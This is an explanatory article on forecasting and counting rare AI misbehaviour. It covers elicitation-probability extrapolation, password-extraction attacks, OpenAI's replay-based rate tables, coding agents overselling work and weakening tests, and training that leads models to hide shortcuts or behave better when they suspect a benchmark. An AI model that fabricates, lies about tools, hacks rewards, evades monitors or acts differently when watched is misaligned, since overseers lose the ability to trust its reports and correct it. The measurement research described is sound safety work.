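The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic trained them from, so the results describe models from 2024. The misbehaviour tested was giving instructions related to 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. A model can reveal the same information in other words, so the probability of the fixed sentence understates the risk of a harmful answer.

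For worst-query risk, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from test sets of 100 to 1,000. They compared the method with a lognormal baseline fitted to all the test scores. The table gives the average size of the errors in powers of ten:

| Quantity | Straight line through the top ten | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
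| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, which is large for a safety forecast. Accuracy varied widely, with 72% of the worst-query forecasts falling within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the average error by 0.7 powers of ten.

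A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. The baseline's bell curve, fitted to typical prompts, evidently gave too little weight to the most dangerous ones.

This result doesn't count against Mullen's lognormal account of software faults, because the baseline here assumes a different distribution. Mullen assumes that the logarithm of a fault's rate follows a bell curve, whereas the baseline assumes a bell curve for the logarithm of −ln p, which involves a second logarithm.

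In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and checked each answer for the substance's keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 powers of ten on average, but they extrapolated less far and covered prompts with much higher probabilities, which leave less room for error on this scale.

Another experiment tested whether a developer's instructions could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. It used 100,000 sets of instructions and 107 multiple-choice questions. The average error for the worst case was 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do in a real task.

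None of these forecasts covered more than 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. Forecasting for a billion prompts from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas real users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own probability estimates. If a share F of test prompts have an elicitation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, when 1% of test prompts exceed the threshold, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The forecasts matched the results well on 7,725 prompts, a random 30% of which were the test set.

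But those prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. With a random split, nearly every request had some rewordings in the test set and others in the deployment set. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it works for new requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate single probabilities that could be inputs to such forecasts.

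### Kinds of prompt that the test set lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed the sources of error in the straight-line forecast. One source is noise, because the ten highest scores vary between test sets. With ten scores, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why only 34% of the 2025 forecasts were underestimates. Another is the curvature of the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

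A third part always makes the forecast too low. If deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack, the line describes only the other kinds. For a kind that makes up a share ε of all prompts, the probability that m test prompts miss it but n deployment prompts include it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

If a kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts will miss it and a deployment of 100,000 will include it. Better curve fitting can't solve the problem, because the scores of the common prompts may contain no information about the missing kind. Software testers face the same difficulty with a fault in code that their inputs never reach.

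Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They gave the model a password and told it never to reveal the password. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% were much stronger attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

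They also tried prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that the dataset's filters had marked as toxic. Here the risk was the probability that the model's answer began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The true worst probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These factors come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, so they overstate the typical error. The errors did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

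Forecasts from real prompts are sometimes too high, however. For Qwen3-0.6B and a similar measure of offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts for other properties of conversations, such as the length of an answer, were mostly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum think this happened because the highest values levelled off while the fitted line kept rising.

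As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, with a rule against making the forecast accurate by raising the risk. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password game, on passwords the model had not seen in training, and 14-fold in a simulated maze with rare traps. A gentler version of the training reduced it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. The first attempts on those prompts ruined the models, and most of their replies consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those attempts as evidence.

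### Probabilities for artificial prompts

An elicitation probability applies to one prompt, but a whole model's failure rate depends on the mix of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) chose a mix that other researchers could reproduce exactly. They drew random numbers and converted them into 40-token prompts, using the numerical representation of tokens inside a second model, the *surrogate*. These prompts are largely nonsense. The team then measured how often a model's answer was extremely long or kept repeating itself, both of which waste computing power.

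To reach rare events, the researchers worked in stages. They tried 1,000 prompts, kept the 100 with the longest answers, and made variations of these, discarding any whose answer was shorter than the shortest of those 100. The tenth of this new set with the longest answers started the next stage. Each stage reaches answers ten times rarer than the one before.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the worst tenth of prompts at the first three stages had answers of at least 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the fourth set, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.4 in 10,000. The search took 3,700 answers, while the same number of random prompts would have produced about one answer of that length. At the medium setting, the estimate was 2.3 in 10,000 for a lower target of 6,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of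 prompts.

For ten open models given prompts from the same surrogate, the share of answers with at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100%. Changing the surrogate could matter as much as changing the model. The rate for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B was 0.93% with one surrogate and 54.5% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that the figures are not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude, so Claude's figure partly reflects the filter.

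The open models always output the most likely token, so each prompt triggered the behaviour either every time or never. Their figures count the prompts that triggered it and don't measure how elicitation probabilities vary. Failures weren't always limited to a few prompts, since Phi-4-reasoning produced an overlong answer to all 200 it received.

### Few dangerous prompts, unknown numbers of faults

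For most of the models and behaviours in these studies, a small share of prompts accounts for most of the risk. For 82% of the harmful requests, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so all the harmful answers observed came from the other 18%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a search that relies on a similar concentration of errors in certain kinds of input. The search learns which inputs are prone to failure and can estimate error rates as low as 0.01%, with a standard error of about 1% of the rate.

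Prompts are inputs, not faults, and a skew in failure rates across inputs doesn't imply the kind of skew across faults that Adams found. Suppose an ordinary program has 100 faults, each triggered by a different one of a million equally common inputs. All the failures come from 0.01% of the inputs, but every fault has the same rate and causes 1% of the failures.

Counting prompts is also arbitrary, because anyone can make more by rewording them. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings often changed the elicitation probability by several powers of ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability was about one in eight million for one request about spreading prejudice, and 28% for the most dangerous of its 25 rewordings. Picking the most dangerous one exaggerates the typical effect, but the two prompts ask for the same thing, so it would be odd to treat them as separate faults with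 rates two million times apart.

There is some evidence that misbehaviour on many prompts shares a cause. Angell and colleagues weakened one refusal signal in each model, with the same settings for every request, and harmful answers to many different requests became more likely. In the password game, training on 33 passwords lowered the highest probability of a leak for seven other passwords by about 40 powers of ten. This single round of training suppressed leaks across many prompts, including attacks optimised against the model, but it may have corrected several weaknesses rather than one.

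To calculate the occurrence rate of each cause, researchers would have to group prompts by cause, multiply each prompt's elicitation probability by how often users send it, and add up the results for each group. A cause that makes thousands of prompts fail rarely could have a higher rate than one that makes a single prompt fail half the time. None of these studies grouped prompts by cause or measured how often users send each one, and it is unclear what should count as a single fault in a trained model.

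## AI misbehaviour counted by kind in realistic use

A random sample of real conversations contains each kind of prompt about as often as users send it, so a developer can use one to estimate how often a model misbehaves in use without measuring the elicitation probability of every prompt. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this before releasing a model and gives rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This list is the closest AI counterpart to Adams's table, although each entry in the list is a kind of behaviour and may have many causes.

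### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind, using fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
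5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The data come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They include only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and exclude business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore cover only part of what people do with these models.

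Models often recognise conventional safety tests, but they are less likely to mistake replayed conversations for tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the material in each set of conventional tests.

### How skewed the rates are

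The table gives the number of flagged replies per 100,000, in order of GPT-5.4's rates after release:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
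| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
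| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The last column adds up to 1,444, so at most 1.4% of GPT-5.4's replies showed any of these behaviours. The four most common kinds, all forms of dishonesty, account for 72% of the total, and the ten least common account for 7%. The most common kind is about 150 times as frequent as the rarest.

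These rates are clearly skewed, but less so than the ones Adams found. In his table, the most frequent fifth of the faults cause about 93% of the failures. The natural logarithms of GPT-5.4's 20 rates have a standard deviation of 1.5, whereas Mullen's values of sigma for operating systems ranged from 2.56 to 3.51.

The list probably understates the real spread, because OpenAI chose to track kinds of misbehaviour it already knew or worried about. A kind that occurs once in a hundred million replies is unlikely to be on the list. False alarms also make the spread look smaller. If a grader wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000, these errors would make up more than half of the self-harm count but less than 1% of the count for fabricated facts.

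The overall skew hardly changed between releases. The four most common kinds made up 71% of the total for GPT-5.2 as well, though the fourth was sexual content rather than lying about tools. The fault rates in Boeing's satellite programs also stayed skewed when the inputs changed.

As with software faults, how often a kind of misbehaviour occurs is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Unsafe help with self-harm is near the bottom of the table, but one such reply could do far more damage than many invented facts.

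### The rarest kinds the method can detect

Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than 2.9 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's conversations. To set this threshold, they assumed that their audit would detect any kind with at least ten cases, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they allowed each kind a 0.5% chance of producing fewer than ten cases. A kind has that chance when its expected number of cases is 20, which in 700,000 conversations is a rate of 2.9 per 100,000.

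The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but many kinds could be too rare to reach its threshold of ten cases. For example, 300 unknown kinds, each with a rate of 0.3 per 100,000 replies, would together affect 90 replies in every 100,000, more than harassment does. Yet there is about a 98% chance that none of them would reach ten cases in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate could help here, but it would require a count of the kinds that the audit saw exactly once.

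OpenAI says it can measure the rate of a known kind of misbehaviour down to about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but would happen about ten times a day if people held 100 million conversations daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, much as importance sampling does for single prompts. However, old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on something only the new model can do.

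The audit found only one new kind of misbehaviour, *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. It appeared with GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was tracking it. When researchers replayed earlier conversations with GPT-5.1, the audit detected the behaviour, so it would have caught it before release. This is weak evidence that the audit can find rarer kinds, because OpenAI says calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its data.

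### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as frequent as predicted. Even so, the four kinds of misbehaviour predicted to be most common were the four most common.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 respond again, in the simulator, to conversations from its own users. They estimate that with a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, and tools are hard to reproduce because their results depend on the outside world.

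The simulation is good at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, exists for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the rates for these nine kinds changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the usual test did so in seven.

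The simulation's advantage over an even simpler forecast is less certain. A forecast that every rate would stay the same from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was about as accurate overall. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds, and for eight of the 11 whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on kinds selected because their rates changed, and a developer can't identify those kinds before release.

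OpenAI registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release in March 2026. It replaced them in April after improving the simulator, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected mistakes in the figures used for comparison, which made both rival forecasts look better.

Outside researchers can use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In OpenAI's trial, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better.

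### Other counts and their denominators

Other published rates are hard to combine with these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, which is about a seventh of GPT-5.4's measured rate. It also forecasts about 20 mental health violations per 100,000 turns, roughly four times GPT-5.4's rate. Neither difference shows that the models changed, because OpenAI had altered its simulation so much that it could not compare GPT-5.5's real rates with the forecasts it had published for that model.

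The simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in that document can be compared because both models answered the same kind of traffic under the same procedure. They predict that violations involving sexual content will rise from about 50 to 70 per 100,000 and mental-health violations will fall from about 30 to 20. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these changes could be due to chance.

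Coding agents have much higher reported rates, but for whole sessions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post for the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. *Overselling* means claiming more success than the work supports, and *monitor evasion* means weakening tests or reviews without permission. Only severe cases count in the table, meaning ones that were flagrant or had serious consequences:

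| Source of sessions | Overselling | Monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own staff | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The two behaviours are about equally common, but this isn't evidence for or against skew, because Zhang picked them after reading sessions and noticing recurring problems, so both were likely to be frequent. The rates differ far more between the two groups of users than between the two behaviours, possibly because people at Transluce give clearer instructions, use different models or do different work.

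A rate per session can't be compared directly with a rate per reply. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work as complete in 0.26% of replies. If each reply carried that risk independently, a session of seven replies would have a 1.8% chance of containing at least one case, the same as the overselling rate in SWE-chat. A session of 100 replies would have a 23% chance.

### What could count as a fault in a trained model

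A trained model has no obvious equivalent of a software fault. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and no small group of them is a mistake in the way that a wrong array index is.

Named kinds of behaviour are a more stable unit to count than prompts, because rewording can multiply prompts. They also let developers compare releases. However, somebody has to decide how to separate the kinds. For example, calculator hacking could reasonably be counted as part of lying about tools, since the model pretends it used a tool to search.

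The boundaries have a large effect on the apparent skew. Suppose a developer merged GPT-5.4's seven kinds of dishonesty into one, or split each of the four most common kinds into ten equal parts by subject, such as medicine or law. The model's replies would be the same in both cases:

| Grouping | Number of kinds | Share of the most common kind | Share of the most common fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
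| As published | 20 | 22% | 72% |
| Seven kinds of dishonesty merged | 14 | 77% | 89% |
| Four most common kinds split into ten each | 56 | 8% | 33% |

These figures assume that no reply belongs to two kinds, but in practice the kinds overlap. OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment in the GPT-5.6 card for that reason. GPT-5.4's combined rate for the two would be between 63 and 102 per 100,000, depending on how much they overlap.

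Counts by kind can also include outputs that were labelled wrongly. On OpenAI's hard prompts, GPT-5.5's score for avoiding hate appeared to drop from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

The closest match to a software fault is a reward, set of examples or omission in training that causes misbehaviour and that developers could correct to remove it. Calculator hacking is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn a reward in training without doing what its developers intended. It is presumably caused by what the training process rewarded. One such cause can produce several named kinds of misbehaviour. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can also begin to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users.

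These causes are hard to find. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from earlier stages, when the model learns from large amounts of text and then from example answers, but they warned that this may not apply to other models. If a behaviour's cause is spread across thousands of training examples, there may be no single fix.

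Researchers could define a fault by training a model twice, with and without a suspected cause, and seeing which behaviours become rarer together when the cause is removed. The combined drop in their rates would be that fault's occurrence rate, comparable in principle with the ones Adams estimated. Doing this for every suspected cause in a large model would take a great deal of computation, and causes that interact would not have separate rates that add up.

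### Whether retraining works like a software fix

Correcting one line of a program usually leaves its other faults unchanged, although it can introduce new ones. Retraining changes weights that the model uses for everything, so it may remove misbehaviour that nobody has seen. In Schwarzer and Niekum's experiment, for example, training on a few passwords also protected others. Retraining may also make unrelated behaviour worse.

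OpenAI's rates show both improvement and deterioration. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000 in real use for five of the nine kinds that OpenAI also covers with its hard prompts:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
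| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| All nine kinds | 195 | 233 | 225 | 274 |

Help with non-violent wrongdoing fell with every release, by almost two-thirds in total. The rate of hate more than tripled, then halved, then doubled. Calculator hacking fell from a very high rate in GPT-5.1 to 11 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35 in GPT-5.4. In ordinary software, a corrected line of code normally stays corrected, though programmers sometimes reintroduce a fault by accident.

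Users and their requests also changed over these months, and OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within a single release than between releases. Replaying conversations removes much of this uncertainty. When both models answered conversations from the same period, GPT-5.4 produced hate more often than GPT-5.2 (25.1 per 100,000, up from 14.3) and helped with violent wrongdoing less often (15.9, down from 26.2). In a separate internal trial with coding agents, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

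Success on the prompts that exposed a problem doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. On the hard prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe replies fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, but in real use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. OpenAI's usual method would have forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 from the hard-prompt results.

The formulas for fixing faults on sight assume that each repair removes one fault and leaves the rates of the others unchanged. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a median factor of about 1.5. If the rates that nobody can measure shift by similar factors, a long record of safe use is weaker evidence about a model's successor than about a program after a few lines are corrected.

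### When training hides the behaviour

Retraining can also make misbehaviour harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to the safety and security of its Gemini 4 Argon model. As part of that work, Google analysed an existing small training run, which was not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

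During the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 888 and left 112 unmentioned. By the end there would be 1,260, with about 801 mentioned and 459 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only 10%. The 61% therefore can't be a fall in the number of shortcuts, and someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

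In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

The same problem could distort OpenAI's counts. Its graders flag a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would be flagged less often without becoming more honest. Replies in which the model reasons that it is being tested also fell, from 10.3 to 2.2 per 100,000, but this could be because GPT-5.4 suspects a test less often or because it just writes about it less.

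In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, on a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in about 10% of attempts, mostly on two of the tasks, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. The lower rate may not reflect a successful repair. On one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

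These tentative results, from a few days of work, suggest that the model had become better at avoiding recognisable traps but still lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. When an automated grader flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations were convincing. But the code used different numbers from those the model had reported.
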